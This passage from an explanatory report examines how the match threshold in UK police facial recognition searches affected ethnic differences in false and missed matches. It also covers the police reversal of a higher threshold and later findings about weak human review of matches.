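| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 cut the difference between Black and White people from 39 to 5.5 points, but increased the ratio from about 4 to more than 100. The ratio is very imprecise because the standard error of the figure for White people is as large as the figure itself. The difference is statistically significant, and it matters more than the ratio to someone who might become a suspect.

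At a threshold of 0.90, the false matches disappeared, but the software missed more matches for some groups than for others. It found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people in the database, 91% for White people and 87% for Black people. Missed matches can hurt victims and slow investigations, while false matches can lead police to innocent people whose photographs are in the database. Calibrating the scores by type of face, as in the face verification studies, might reduce both gaps without such a high threshold.

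Who is falsely matched also depends on the mix of people police search for. The laboratory estimated that if searches followed the pattern of arrests, about 9% of top false matches at a threshold of 0.70 would be Black women, although they made up only 1% of arrests. The real figure could be quite different, because Black women made up about a sixth of the test database.

### What the police did with the threshold

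*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. They reversed the decision the next month after forces complained of getting fewer leads. According to police documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

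That fall does not show how much useful information the police lost, because the lost leads include false matches as well as true ones. In the laboratory test, even the move from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the true matches. Real searches often use worse images, so the police may have lost a larger share. To justify the reversal, they would need to show how many of the lost leads were correct, and for which groups.

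The Home Office and police leaders have refused to disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test puts the success rate at the police setting above 99% for people in the database. In the laboratory's figures, that rate fits a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, not 0.85 or 0.90. At about 0.80 or lower, false matches differed sharply by ethnicity. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, learned of the bias only in late 2025, and its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) expressed disappointment.

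The Home Office's main defence is that people check the results. A trained operator and an investigator must both review a possible match, and the police must look for other evidence before they act. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although nobody knows how many people the police have questioned because of a false match. The Home Office has also bought a replacement algorithm that it says can run without significant differences between groups.

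A later inspection found weaknesses in the human checks. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, not evidence. Some made too few further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the match. If reviewers tend to accept what the software returns, a low threshold exposes more innocent people to investigation, and Black and Asian people are more likely to be among them. In November 2026 the government promised legal safeguards and an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).
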